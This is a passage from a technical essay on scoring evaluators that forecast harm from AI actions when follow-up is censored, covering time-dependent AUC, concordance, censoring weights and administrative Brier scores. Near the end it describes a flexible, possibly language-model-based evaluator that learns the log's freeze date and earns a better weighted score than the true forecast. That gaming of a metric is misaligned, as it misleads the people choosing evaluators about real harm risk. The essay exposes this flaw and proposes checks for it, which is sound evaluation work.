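Blanche, Latouche and Viallon (2012) call this the cumulative/dynamic version in *Time-dependent AUC with right-censored data*. This version is cumulative because an action that caused harm on any day up to τ counts as harmful, and dynamic because the harmless group shrinks as τ increases.

The incident/dynamic version compares actions that cause harm on day t exactly with those still harmless on that day:

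c(t) = P(r₁ > r₂ | T₁ = t, T₂ > t).

This is the same c(t) used earlier to explain the bias in Harrell's index. Heagerty and Zheng (2005), in *Survival model predictive accuracy and ROC curves*, showed that concordance is an average of c(t) over the days up to the cut-off, weighted by f(t)S(t). The weights have this form because the first harm in a pair occurs on day t if one action causes harm that day and the other has not yet caused any.

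The cumulative version compares an action that causes harm on day 10 with actions that are still harmless on day 90, not day 10, so it is not an average of this kind. It leaves out every pair in which both actions cause harm by day 90, whereas under concordance these pairs count and the evaluator gets credit for predicting which harm came first. In published results, "c-index" sometimes means concordance and sometimes the cumulative/dynamic AUC. From here on, AUC means the cumulative/dynamic version.

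### Why the harmless actions need no weights

When follow-up is incomplete, a pair is usable only if one action's harm was observed by τ and the other action was still under follow-up without harm at τ. Uno, Cai and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Prediction Rules for t-Year Survivors With Censored Regression Models*, weighted the usable pairs to make up for the lost ones. Hung and Chiang independently proposed the same kind of estimate in 2010.

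A harm on day Yᵢ enters the records with probability G(Yᵢ), and an action that is harmless at τ does so with probability G(τ). A pair of the two therefore gets the weight

1 / (G(Yᵢ) G(τ)).

If one curve G holds for all actions, G(τ) is the same for every pair, so it cancels when we divide the total for correctly ordered pairs by the total for all usable pairs. The factor 1/G(Yᵢ) stays because early harms are more likely than late ones to be recorded.

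Without weights, dropping the unknown outcomes leaves too high a proportion of harms in the sample. That proportion biases an estimate of the harm rate but not the AUC, because the AUC compares pairs of one harmful and one harmless action. However, early harms are also overrepresented among the remaining harms, and this can bias the AUC. If an evaluator recognises early and late harms equally well, the unweighted AUC is still right in large samples.

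Of the eight actions, A1, A3 and A5 are harmful at τ = 90, and A7 and A8 are known to be harmless, so 6 of the 28 pairs are usable. Evaluators P and Q are the same as in the comparison of Harrell's and Uno's indices.

| Harmful action | Weight per pair | Usable pairs | P's correct pairs | Q's correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A5 | 1.46 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
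| Weighted total | | 7.25 | 4.33 | 7.25 |

P scores 4.33/7.25 = 0.60 and Q scores 1.00. Without weights, P would score 4/6 = 0.67. Weighting lowers its score because its one mistake concerns the latest of the three harms, which has the largest weight. Q is not penalized for rating A1 below A3 and A5, since all three caused harm before the horizon.

Q's perfect score is partly due to missing outcomes, because Q rated A1 below A2 and A4, whose outcomes are unknown. If A2, A4 and A6 all stayed harmless, the AUC on complete outcomes would be 0.67 for P and 0.87 for Q. If all three caused harm by day 90, it would be 0.83 for P and 1.00 for Q. Q has the higher AUC in all eight combinations of the missing outcomes, but it did not have the higher concordance in all eight.

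An error in G also distorts these weights less than the weights in Uno's concordance, which use the square of 1/G. Uno and colleagues do not assume that the model behind the ratings is correct. They also derive confidence intervals for the difference between two sets of ratings, which a buyer choosing between P and Q would want.

All this depends on follow-up being unrelated to the ratings. If it is related to them, G(τ) differs from action to action and no longer cancels. Another approach allows for this by estimating from the records how the probability of harm by τ varies with the rating, then using that probability to count each action as partly harmful and partly harmless. The analyst should not use the evaluator's own forecasts as these probabilities, because an evaluator that only ever forecasts 0 or 1 would then get a perfect AUC, whatever happened.

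Researchers sometimes ignore censoring altogether. Grosser, Foes and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities of Existing Models*, study forecasts of when carriers of the gene for Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder, will be diagnosed. They describe earlier comparisons that used ordinary ROC analysis, although between 77 and 88 per cent of the patients in the major recent studies had no diagnosis when follow-up ended. Trial planners use the ROC curve to choose the risk threshold above which they recruit patients. Grosser and colleagues found that thresholds chosen with methods that ignore censoring lead to trials with too few patients to detect a treatment's effect.

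### A correct order that concordance marks down

Suppose there are two types of action. Type E causes harm within the first 30 days with probability 0.3, and otherwise never does. Type F causes harm only after day 30, and does so by day 90 with probability 0.4. F is therefore riskier over 90 days. Consider one action of each type, with both outcomes known.

| What happens by day 90 | Probability | Counts in concordance for | Counts in AUC(90) for |
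|---|---|---|---|
| Only E causes harm | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | E riskier | E riskier |
| Only F causes harm | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | F riskier | F riskier |
| Both cause harm, E first | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | E riskier | neither |
| Neither causes harm | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | neither | neither |

An evaluator that correctly rates F as riskier gets a concordance of 0.28/0.58 = 0.48. One that rates E as riskier gets 0.30/0.58 = 0.52, so the wrong order scores higher. The AUC at day 90 is higher for the correct order (0.28/0.46 = 0.61) than for the wrong one (0.39).

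The two measures disagree only because of the third row. When both actions cause harm, E always does so first, so whoever rated E higher scores the point under concordance. A larger sample would not change this, and neither would Uno's weights, which would all be 1 because nothing in the example is censored.

Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) call a ranking measure proper for a horizon if no rating based on the recorded features can score higher than the true risk of the event by that horizon. In *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, they prove that AUC at the same horizon always meets this condition, but concordance may not.

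The proof for AUC treats flagging an action as a statistical test. For any share of harmless actions that the team is willing to flag by mistake, the Neyman–Pearson lemma for such tests shows that the team catches the largest share of harmful actions by flagging those whose features are most over-represented among harmful actions compared with harmless ones. Bayes' theorem shows that these are the actions with the highest true risk by τ. Ranking actions by true risk therefore gives the highest ROC curve at every point, and so the largest area under it.

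For concordance, they prove that the true risk does attain the highest value under a condition on the hazard, which is the rate at which harm occurs on a given day among actions that are still harmless. If one action has a higher hazard than another on some day, it must have the higher hazard on every day up to the cut-off. A Cox model satisfies this because its factors are constant over time. E and F violate it, because E's hazard is higher before day 30 and F's is higher afterwards. The condition applies to the true hazards, so choosing a forecasting model that satisfies it does not make it hold.

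Their own counterexample is more extreme. A single feature determines only the timing of the event. Low values make it come either very early or very late, and high values concentrate it around time 1. By time 1 the risk is 63 per cent for everybody, so for that horizon there is nothing to rank. The AUC at time 1 is accordingly 50 per cent for any rating based on the feature. Yet rating by the feature gets a concordance of 61.9 per cent with a cut-off at time 1.2, against 50 per cent for the true risk. Moving the cut-off to the horizon itself makes it worse, with 67.9 per cent for the misleading rating. (The paper gives these figures for rating high values as riskier. By its own formulas, low values lead to earlier events more often, so the sign should be reversed, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

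The choice of measure also matters on real data. Blanche and colleagues fitted Cox models to five sets of patient records and used them to predict the risk of an event within five years. The last two columns give Uno's index, first with a cut-off at five years and then with all the available follow-up.

| Data | Follow-up (years) | AUC at 5 years | Concordance to 5 years | Concordance, all follow-up |
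|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 13.1 | 0.892 | 0.834 | 0.771 |
| Lymphoma | 31.1 | 0.640 | 0.613 | 0.637 |
| Breast cancer | 7.3 | 0.754 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Stroke | 11.7 | 0.755 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Kidney cancer | 17.0 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.672 |

The AUC is higher than the concordance to five years in every row, though Blanche and colleagues point out that it can also be lower. One likely reason for the higher values is that the AUC leaves out pairs of patients who both had the event within five years, whose risks tend to be similar and hard to order. Two papers using different measures could therefore report 0.81 and 0.67 for the same model. Each data set has only one model, so the table does not show that choosing by concordance led to a wrong one.

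Blanche and colleagues limit their criticism to forecasts of risk by a fixed time. If an overseer can watch only one of two actions and wants to catch whichever goes wrong first, E is the right choice and should score higher, as it does under concordance. *Efficient nonparametric estimators of discrimination measures with censored survival data* (2024) also recommends AUC for a fixed horizon, and adds that concordance without a cut-off cannot in general be estimated, because the records contain no information about the order of harms after the longest follow-up.

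### Repairing concordance with hazards

Letting an action's rating change over time might repair concordance. Blanche and colleagues also show in their proof that, on any day t, c(t) is highest when actions are rated by their true hazard on that day. Concordance is an average of c(t), so it would be highest for a rating that follows the hazard from day to day. A single fixed rating cannot do this if the hazards cross.

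*A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (Gandy and Matcham, 2022) introduces an index that compares the forecast hazards of each pair of actions on the day of the pair's first harm. Gandy and Matcham prove that, in large samples, the true hazards get the best value, and a time-varying rating can match it only by putting actions in the same order as the true hazards, except where hazards are tied or at times that no pair reaches. As with log loss, the proof needs conditional independence but no estimate of G. The value of the index still depends on follow-up, because the index does not replace pairs lost to censoring.

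Antolini's index also lets the order change from day to day, but it compares the forecast probabilities of harm by each day, not the hazards. Gandy and Matcham tested the difference by simulating 2,000 individuals in two groups. The first group had a constant hazard of 0.5 and the second had a hazard equal to the time t, so the hazards crossed at t = 0.5. Follow-up ended by t = 1.1. They compared the true model with three false ones over 100 data sets. The table gives each model's average index.

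| What the index compares | True model | Second group's hazard ten times too high after 0.5 | First group's hazard halved | Second group's hazard halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at the first event | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Probability so far (Antolini) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Probability by time 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With Antolini's index, the true model came first in none of the 100 data sets. With the hazard, it came first in 98, always tied with the first false model. The bottom row shows the same problem as E and F. By time 1.05 the second group has the slightly higher true risk, but the first group's events tend to come earlier, so the model with the wrong order scores best. Gandy and Matcham chose the set-up to make such failures possible, and they say more studies would be needed to show how common they are.

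They also trained a neural network, DeepHit, on simulated data in which one group had a high hazard for five periods and then a low one, and the other group had the reverse. When the training objective included a version of Antolini's index, the groups' predicted cumulative hazards crossed several periods too early. When they used the hazard instead, the predicted curves were about right. So training on an improper ranking measure can distort the forecasts themselves.

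The repair works, but concordance still does not measure 90-day risk. In the example with E and F, ordering by the true hazards puts E first until day 30 and F first from then on, which gets every usable pair right and scores 1.00. An evaluator that puts F's risk by day 90 at 0.1 instead of 0.4 has the same order of hazards on every day, so it also scores 1.00. But it wrongly ranks E as the riskier type over 90 days, and its AUC at day 90 is 0.39. The true model and the first false model in the simulation tie for the same reason.

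The hazard version also requires the evaluator to estimate a hazard, so it can't score an evaluator that forecasts only the probability of harm by day 90. A hazard is harder to estimate than a cumulative probability. Gandy and Matcham had to smooth their Kaplan-Meier curves to obtain hazards, and they warn that this works less well with little data.

### What a high AUC can hide

AUC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, so it cannot be strictly proper for probabilities. Suppose one evaluator correctly gives action types E and F risks of 0.30 and 0.40, and another multiplies every forecast by one tenth, giving 0.03 and 0.04. Both have the same AUC. Among 1,000 actions of each type, the first evaluator expects 700 harms, which is about what will happen, and the second expects 70. A rule that halts every action with a risk above 5 per cent would halt all of them under the first evaluator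 and none under the second. The Brier score penalizes this error, and the second evaluator's score is worse by 0.10 on average.

AUC also doesn't depend on how common harm is. Suppose a threshold flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the team gets 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. If only 10 are harmful, it gets 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. The ROC curve, and therefore the AUC, is the same in both cases, but in the second so few alarms are correct that the team may well stop reading them.

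Like concordance, AUC gives no extra weight to the top of the list. A team that can examine only 20 actions should therefore look at the left end of the ROC curve, where few harmless actions have been flagged, rather than the area under the whole curve.

### Fixing τ, and the curve over τ

With E and F, which evaluator scores higher depends on the horizon τ. By day 30, only E can have caused harm, so an evaluator that always rates E higher has an AUC of 1.00 on mixed pairs, and one that always rates F higher has an AUC of 0. By day 90, their AUCs are 0.39 and 0.61. Anyone who may choose τ after seeing the results can choose which evaluator wins. The analyst should base the horizon on the decision being made, for example on how long the company can still reverse a change to its code, and record it before scoring.

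Fixing τ also mostly solves the problem that Sonabend and colleagues call C-hacking, because F(90) is the obvious rating to use for AUC at day 90. An evaluator with the true curves would then correctly rate E higher for day 30 and F higher for day 90.

If several horizons matter, the analyst can plot AUC against τ. Blanche and colleagues did this for blood clotting time as a predictor of death or transplant in the liver patients, with horizons from 2 to 10 years. At 8 years, the AUC was close to 0.5, so clotting time seemed to be no better than random guessing at separating patients who had an event by then from the rest. Concordance stayed above 0.5 at every cut-off. Blanche and colleagues present the curves as an illustration, without showing their statistical uncertainty, so the dip at 8 years may be partly due to chance.

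A typical reason for measuring accuracy over time, given by Bansal and Heagerty (2018), is that a model may identify patients at high risk of dying within 90 days but be less accurate for later deaths. The cumulative AUC shows such a decline only slowly, because early harms remain in the harmful group at every later horizon. Suppose half of all harms by day 90 occur in the first 30 days. An evaluator rates these early harms above actions that are harmless at day 90 in 95 per cent of pairs, but rates later harms above them in only 55 per cent. Its AUC at day 90 is 0.75, even though it is barely better than chance for harms in the last 60 days. Comparing only the harms after day 30 with the harmless actions would show this, as would the incident version, c(t).

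An AUC that rises with the horizon is equally hard to interpret. *A Streamlined Protocol for Developing a Clinicopathological Prediction Model for Patient Survival* reports AUCs of 0.698, 0.765 and 0.825 at one, three and five years after surgery for pancreatic cancer, and presents the rise as a sign that the model separates patients better over time. But the number of survivors fell from 70 at one year to 31 at three years and 20 at five. At five years, each survivor accounts for a twentieth of the comparisons, so moving one survivor from the lowest predicted risk to the highest would lower the AUC by about 0.05.

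The survivors at five years are also a different group from the survivors at one year. Some of the rise may come from comparing deaths with people who were healthier to begin with, rather than from a change in how well the model works. The survey by Blanche and colleagues describes an incident/static version that avoids this by comparing each day's harms with one fixed group, the actions still harmless on some late day. The curve then shows how well the evaluator distinguishes earlier and later harms from that group. Only actions with long follow-up can belong to the group, so a developer with a few months of logs would have very few of them.

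## When follow-up differs between kinds of action

The censoring weights for the Brier score, Uno's concordance and the AUC have so far come from a single curve, G(t), applied to every action. Few developers follow all actions equally, so G averages over different kinds of action. The average can mislead in two ways, depending on whether actions drop out before or after the harms occur.

Suppose half of a company's actions touch a live system, and each has a 0.5 risk of causing harm by day 90. The other half run in a sandbox (a closed test environment), and each has a 0.1 risk. The company follows 30 per cent of the live actions to day 90 and 90 per cent of the sandboxed ones. Within each kind, follow-up is unrelated to harm.

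### Miscounting the kinds of action

If every action that drops out does so immediately, before any harm, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the single G is 0.6 from the first day to day 90, and every known outcome gets a weight of 1/0.6 = 1.67. The correct weights would be 1/0.3 = 3.33 for live actions and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for sandboxed ones. A live action therefore counts half as much as it should (0.3/0.6), and a sandboxed one counts 1.5 times as much as it should (0.9/0.6).

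If an evaluator forecasts q for live actions and r for sandboxed ones, its expected score is

½ × 0.5 × [0.25 + (q − 0.5)²] + ½ × 1.5 × [0.09 + (r − 0.1)²].

Both squared terms are smallest when the forecast matches the true risks, so the true forecast still scores best. But imperfect evaluators can change rank, as they did in the sample made up mostly of code changes. Suppose Alder is right about live actions and Birch is right about sandboxed ones.

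| Evaluator | Forecast, live | Forecast, sandboxed | True excess loss | Excess loss with a single G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Birch | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

On complete outcomes, Alder's excess loss over the true forecast is ½ × 0.20² = 0.020, and Birch's is ½ × 0.25² = 0.031. Using a single G multiplies Alder's excess loss by 1.5, to 0.030, and Birch's by 0.5, to 0.016, so Birch gets the better score even though Alder is the better evaluator.

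### Miscounting the harms

Now assume that all harms occur in the first few days and actions start to drop out only after that, so the company sees every harm. This is common when an attack shows its effects quickly and logs expire weeks later. Among 1,000 live actions, 500 cause harm, 150 are confirmed harmless on day 90, and 350 drop out. Among 1,000 sandboxed actions, 100 cause harm, 810 are confirmed harmless, and 90 drop out.

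When the first actions drop out, 1,400 are still under follow-up, and 960 of those remain on day 90. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of G(90) is therefore 960/1,400 = 0.686. Each harm gets a weight of 1, and each action confirmed harmless gets a weight of 1/0.686 = 1.458.

| Kind of action | Weighted harms | Weighted harmless actions | Best-scoring forecast | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 500 | 219 | 500/719 = 0.70 | 0.50 |
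| Sandboxed | 100 | 1,181 | 100/1,281 = 0.08 | 0.10 |

In this case the true forecast no longer scores best. An evaluator that predicts risks of 0.70 and 0.08 gets an expected score of 0.122, which is better than the 0.136 for one that predicts the true risks. With complete outcomes, the true risks would score better, at 0.170 compared with 0.190. Checking the totals would not reveal the problem, because the weights correctly add up to 2,000 and the overall harm rate of 600/2,000 = 0.30 is also correct.

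(The estimate of 0.686 is higher than the average follow-up probability of 0.6 because half of the live actions have left the count by causing harm before anything drops out. Using 0.6 instead would not help, since the best-scoring forecasts would then be 0.67 and 0.07.)

Here evaluators score better by exaggerating the difference between the two kinds of action. If the company followed 90 per cent of live actions and 30 per cent of sandboxed ones, the best-scoring forecasts would be 0.36 and 0.16, so evaluators would score better by understating the difference. The second case may be more common, because a sensible company watches its risky actions for longer.

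Both examples are cases of one formula. For actions with features x, let G(t|x) be their own follow-up probability, and let

a = ∫ f(t|x) × G(t|x)/G(t) dt, from 0 to τ, and b = S(τ|x) × G(τ|x)/G(τ).

The expected score is (1 − q)²a + q²b, which is smallest at q = a/(a + b). If the ratio G(t|x)/G(t) is the same at every time up to τ, it multiplies a and b by the same factor, which cancels, so the true risk is still the best forecast. This happens when all the dropouts come at once. If the ratio falls over time, as it does for live actions when the dropouts come late, b shrinks more than a, and the best forecast is higher than the true risk.

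### A false forecast that beats the truth

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) derives this expected score and tests it on a million simulated records. The records come from two groups in which events occur at the same constant rate, after 10 units of time on average. One group has complete follow-up, while follow-up in the other ends at random, after 1 unit on average. The false forecast is correct for the group with complete follow-up, but for the other group it puts the average time to the event at 4 units instead of 10.

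At time 4, the true probability of an event is 0.33, and the false forecast for the poorly followed group is 0.63. With a single G, the false forecast had a better (lower) Brier score than the true one, 0.204 against 0.220. It also had a better integrated score, 0.031 against 0.032. The true forecast had the better log loss, 1.795 against 1.820.

(The paper puts one record in ten in the fully followed group, but its figures fit groups of equal size. The formula gives the false forecast 0.205 with equal groups and 0.190 with the stated split. It loses to neither on the true forecast's 0.221, so the conclusion stands.)

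In this example, the two groups have the same risk, so the event time and the censoring time are independent both within each group and overall. Plain independence is therefore not enough to justify a single G when forecasts can differ between groups. Zobolas and colleagues assume plain independence and state that the proposition behind their proofs applies equally to forecasts that depend on features, but the example of Rindt and colleagues contradicts this for the weighted Brier score.

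Rindt and colleagues list the Brier score among the improper scores because its weights are hard to estimate, not because the score itself is flawed. This agrees with the proof by Jonkers and colleagues, which requires the correct G for each combination of features.

### Weights that depend on the features

Replacing G(t) with G(t|x) in every weight fixes this. The ratios in the formula all become 1, so a is the true risk and b is one minus the true risk. In the example with late dropouts, the 150 live actions confirmed harmless now weigh 3.33 each and count as 500, and the 810 sandboxed ones weigh 1.11 each and count as 900. The best-scoring forecasts are again 0.5 and 0.1.

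Thomas Gerds and Martin Schumacher proved in 2006 that the Brier score with such weights approaches the value it would have on complete outcomes. This result depends on a model of follow-up whose estimates approach the true G(t|x) as the sample grows (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, 2025), and the evaluator's model may not meet this condition.

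In 2013 Gerds and other colleagues extended the approach to concordance. If action i causes harm first, on day Yᵢ, the pair of i and j gets the weight

1 / (G(Yᵢ|xᵢ) × G(Yᵢ|xⱼ)),

which replaces the square in Uno's weight with one factor for each action. With early dropouts, both actions in a pair of sandboxed actions stay under follow-up with probability 0.81, and both in a pair of live ones with probability 0.09. Uno's index gives the two kinds of pair the same weight, so it favours an evaluator that is good at ordering sandboxed actions. In the AUC, the harmless action's factor becomes G(τ|xⱼ).

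*Concordance for prognostic models with competing risks* uses the same idea for data in which one kind of event, such as death from a different disease, can prevent another. It states that the model of follow-up must be correct and that G(τ|x) must stay above some positive constant for every x. One possible model of follow-up is a Cox model that treats the end of follow-up as the event.

The analyst also has to decide which features to include in x. A feature that predicts follow-up belongs there if it also predicts harm, as the live system does, or if any evaluator can use it. The second condition applies even when the feature is unrelated to harm, because the groups of Rindt and colleagues did not differ in risk and the false forecast still got the better score. Any other feature that predicts follow-up can be left out. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*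 (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) names two limits to the repair: the model may have the wrong form, and follow-up may depend on something that nobody recorded.

### A version too new to judge

Some features predict follow-up too well. Suppose a developer runs each new model version through a batch of tasks on its release day and freezes the data on 1 October. The release date then determines C exactly. Actions by a version released on 3 June have 120 days of follow-up, and actions by one released on 1 September have 30.

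The version seems to belong in x, because a new version may be more or less dangerous than the last. But the September version has G(90|x) = 0, which violates positivity. Leaving the version out avoids this, but is reasonable only if the two versions carry the same risk. The analyst can compare their harms over the first 30 days now, but must wait until 30 November to compare the rest.

Leaving the version out of G does not solve the problem if the evaluators can still see the version. Suppose the two batches are the same size and equally dangerous, with 10 per cent of actions causing harm in the first 30 days and another 10 per cent by day 90. A single G for both batches is 1 up to day 30 and 0.5 after that. The true forecast, 0.20 for every action, gets an expected score of 0.160, the same as it would get if all outcomes were known.

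Another evaluator gives each June action a 0.20 probability of harm and predicts certain harm for every September action. It scores 0.128, because the only September actions counted are those that caused harm, and its forecast was right for all of them. On complete outcomes it would score 0.48, far worse than the true probabilities would.

An evaluator can behave like this without being designed to cheat. If its developers train it to predict harm by day 90 and drop the training records with unknown outcomes, every remaining September record shows harm. The evaluator then learns to predict harm for every new version, and these predictions appear accurate on test records from the same log with the same freeze date.

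### Classifiers that learn the freeze date

Kvamme and Borgan came across this problem in data from KKBox, a music streaming service. They wanted to predict how long customers keep their subscriptions, and follow-up ended on 29 January 2017 for all customers. They trained two neural networks on 100,000 customers and scored them on another 100,000. One network estimated the risk of leaving at each stage among customers still under follow-up, so it used each customer's record until follow-up of that customer ended. The other was a set of classifiers, one for each horizon, each trained without the customers whose outcome at that horizon was unknown.

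Dropping the unknown outcomes should make the classifiers overestimate how many customers leave, and the error should grow with the horizon. Yet when the weights came from a single Kaplan-Meier curve, the classifiers got better Brier scores than the other network at long horizons. When the weights came from a neural network that used the customers' features, the classifiers generally scored worse than the other network, but they still scored better at the longest horizons. The ranking also depended on the largest weight that Kvamme and Borgan allowed.

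Nobody knows the true curves for KKBox, so Kvamme and Borgan reproduced the effect in simulations. In the simplest one, every individual had the same constant risk, adding up to about 57 per cent by time 100, and censoring times were spread evenly between 0 and 100. They trained one classifier without any information about the censoring times and another with a feature that revealed them. The second classifier's forecasts stayed close to the true curve until the individual's censoring time and then jumped to certain harm.

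With Kaplan-Meier weights, this classifier scored better than the truth. With weights from each individual's exact G, even the classifier without the information scored better than the truth. On complete outcomes, the truth scored clearly better than both classifiers.

In two further, less extreme simulations, the networks had to infer C from ordinary features that were unrelated to the risk of the event. In one, C depended on the features in a complicated way, and the classifiers could not learn it well enough to benefit. They did worse on every score except the one with exact weights. In the other, C depended in a simple way on only five features, and the classifiers got better weighted scores even though their forecasts were worse when scored on complete outcomes.

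Kvamme and Borgan describe the simplest simulation as a worst case and expect the problem mainly with flexible models that can predict C precisely. Conventional statistical models are unlikely to have it. But a harm evaluator built on a language model is flexible, and it might predict C from the release dates, version numbers and timestamps that an agent's log usually contains.

### Scoring only actions that are old enough

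When the analyst knows C for every action, including those that caused harm, the score needs no weights. Kvamme and Borgan propose the administrative Brier score, which is the average of (outcome − q)² over the actions with C ≥ τ. Whether an action enters the average depends only on its age at the freeze, so the true forecast has the best expected score even if the features reveal C. On this score, the true forecast did better than the classifiers in the simulations, and the classifiers did worse than the other network on KKBox.

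The administrative score leaves out some known harms. Suppose 20 of 100 June actions have caused harm by day 90, and 10 of 100 September actions have caused harm so far. The score uses only the June actions, which have a harm rate of 0.20. Adding the 10 known September harms without the 90 September actions whose outcomes are still unknown would raise the rate to 30/110 = 0.27, the usual bias from dropping unknown outcomes.

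When the censoring time C is known, the censored Brier score of Jonkers and colleagues can be computed without averaging over censoring times, and it ranks evaluators in the same order as the administrative score. They add that C and T may still be dependent even when C is known, because an unrecorded factor can affect both.

The drawback is that the score cannot assess any 90-day forecast for the September version. An evaluator that predicts certain harm for all September actions no longer gains from doing so, but it is not penalised either. In the example with two batches, it scores 0.160, the same as the true forecast. Similarly, in the simplest simulation, the classifier that was given C scored almost as well as the true curve.

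This matters because buyers usually ask about the newest version. The analyst can score 30-day forecasts for that version now and 90-day forecasts later, and can hide the freeze date, and anything that reveals it, from the evaluators. The analyst can also test evaluators by showing them the same action with two different dates. If the forecast jumps for the recent date while the version stays the same, the evaluator has probably learned about follow-up rather than harm.

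Many logs have both kinds of censoring, because some customers leave before the freeze. The analyst then knows C for actions that stay open but not for actions that cause harm, since nobody knows when those customers would have left. One solution is to keep only actions that are at least 90 days old at the freeze and weight them for departures alone. The freeze cannot censor these actions before day 90, so the model of follow-up doesn't need their dates.

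### When an evaluator in use decides who is watched

Follow-up can also depend on an evaluator's ratings. Suppose Alder is already in use, and the company watches actions for longer if Alder flags them as risky. Alder flags half of the actions. The company follows 90 per cent of the flagged actions and 30 per cent of the others to day 90, and stops following the rest at once. The true risks are 0.4 for flagged actions and 0.1 for the others, so the overall risk is 0.25.

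The company wants to compare Alder with Birch, which has no access to Alder's flags. Suppose the recorded features are the same for all actions, so Birch gives every action the same probability. Of 2,000 actions, the company follows 900 flagged actions, 360 of which caused harm, and 300 unflagged actions, 30 of which caused harm. With a single G, Birch's best-scoring forecast is 390/1,200 = 0.325 instead of 0.25.

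Log loss has the same problem. An action that drops out at once adds nothing to the loss, so the best single forecast is again 0.325. Log loss requires independence, which fails here because the flag affects follow-up and is related to harm, and Birch has no access to it.

Using a single G can also make the evaluator in use score better than a more accurate rival. Suppose Birch learns to use other information to distinguish the two kinds of action, and forecasts 0.32 for the flagged actions and 0.10 for the others. Alder, the evaluator in use, forecasts 0.40 and zero. Birch has the lower excess loss on complete outcomes (0.0032 against 0.0050), but a single G reverses the order, giving 0.0048 for Birch and 0.0025 for Alder. Alder's errors are all on the actions it rated low, and those ratings reduced follow-up, so a single G gives the errors too little weight.

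The correct weights are 1/0.9 for flagged actions and 1/0.3 for the others, whichever evaluator the analyst is scoring, so G must depend on Alder's rating even when the analyst is scoring only Birch. The rating is a fixed record of what determined the follow-up, and Alder cannot change the weights by submitting new forecasts to be scored. Using the rating is therefore different from letting an evaluator fill in its own missing outcomes.

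If Alder computes its ratings only from recorded features, a model of follow-up could in principle use those features instead of the rating. But the model would have to reproduce Alder's calculations, so it's easier to include the rating. If Alder updates its ratings while the company is watching, the weights have to reflect each update from the day it changes the follow-up.

Because the company sets the monitoring rule, it can also make sure the weights exist. If it stops monitoring all low-rated actions at day 30, it violates positivity and never records Alder's late misses. If it instead follows a random 5 per cent of them to day 90, each can stand in for 20. The company then knows G from the design and doesn't have to estimate it, provided nothing else ends the follow-up.

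### Fitting the model of follow-up

When the company has not set G by design, somebody has to estimate it, and researchers disagree about which records to use. Gerds and Schumacher used the same test records that they scored the forecasts on. Kvamme and Borgan used the training records, because a flexible model can overfit the test records. Others have combined the two.

Prince and colleagues compared the three choices in simulations with 1,000 data sets per setting. They varied the share of censored records from 20 to 80 per cent and the size of the training and test sets from 25 to 500 records. For each choice, they measured how far the weighted Brier score was from its expected value on complete outcomes.

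When follow-up did not depend on the features, fitting G to the test records rather than the training records made no systematic difference. When follow-up did depend on them, fitting G to the test records gave slightly more accurate scores. The same was true for several kinds of model when Prince and colleagues added 50 irrelevant features to the 10 relevant ones. They found no sign that fitting G to the test records made the scores too favourable.

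The form of the model mattered more. When follow-up depended on the features, a Cox model of G gave more accurate scores than a single Kaplan-Meier curve, especially with 100 records or more. With very few records, no choice was reliable. Prince and colleagues report that errors of 0.2 to 0.3 are not uncommon in small samples. Those errors are about as large as 0.25, the worst score that a forecast of 0.50 for every action can get on complete outcomes.

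They also fitted models to the records of 121,798 breast-cancer patients, about 93 per cent of them censored. With the default settings of a random forest, the Brier score depended on which records they used to fit G. After they tuned the settings to the data, the differences nearly disappeared. At least some of the untuned models must have been wrong, because their scores differed. The tuned models could also be wrong despite their agreement, since the true score is unknown here.

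These experiments test whether the score has the right value, but not whether using it to compare evaluators leads to the right choice. Even a small error could reverse the ranking of evaluators whose scores are close.

For AI actions, the strongest reason to fit G to the test records is that follow-up changes over time. A company may have kept its logs for a year when it trained the evaluators but for three months when it tests them. Prince and colleagues recommend fitting G to the test records whenever censoring differs between the training and test sets.

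Analysts can choose between models of follow-up using log loss, which doesn't require G. This avoids the apparent circularity that Rindt and colleagues point out, in which scoring one forecast requires another forecast that must also be scored. The analyst swaps the roles of harm and the end of follow-up, so a model of follow-up scores −log ĝ(Y) if follow-up ended first and −log Ĝ(Y) if harm came first, where ĝ is its forecast density of C. If C and T are conditionally independent, the true G has the best expected score.

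A simpler check is to add up the weights for each kind of action. With the correct G, an action's expected weight is a + b = F(τ|x) + S(τ|x) = 1, so each total should be close to the number of actions of that kind. In the example with late dropouts, the single G gives the 1,000 live actions a total weight of 719 and the 1,000 sandboxed ones 1,281. Fitting a separate Kaplan-Meier curve to each kind makes the totals right automatically, so the check is then useful only for features that the model leaves out. A wrong model can still pass, because too much weight on harms can offset too little weight on harmless actions.

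### One model of follow-up for every evaluator

Jonkers and colleagues recommend fitting G either on a separate sample or by cross-fitting. In cross-fitting, the analyst divides the records into, for example, five parts, fits G on four of them, uses it to weight the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been weighted. The parts and the fitted models stay the same for all evaluators. Otherwise, a difference between two scores could come from using different models of follow-up.

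They also tested how much a wrong G matters. In one simulation, follow-up depended on recorded features, but they deliberately estimated G with one curve for everybody. With a Kaplan-Meier curve, the true forecast still ranked first among five on each of three scores. With a Weibull curve, it came second on one of them, a Brier score computed on a time grid. It scored 0.1279, while a forecast that put slightly too much probability on late events scored 0.1273.

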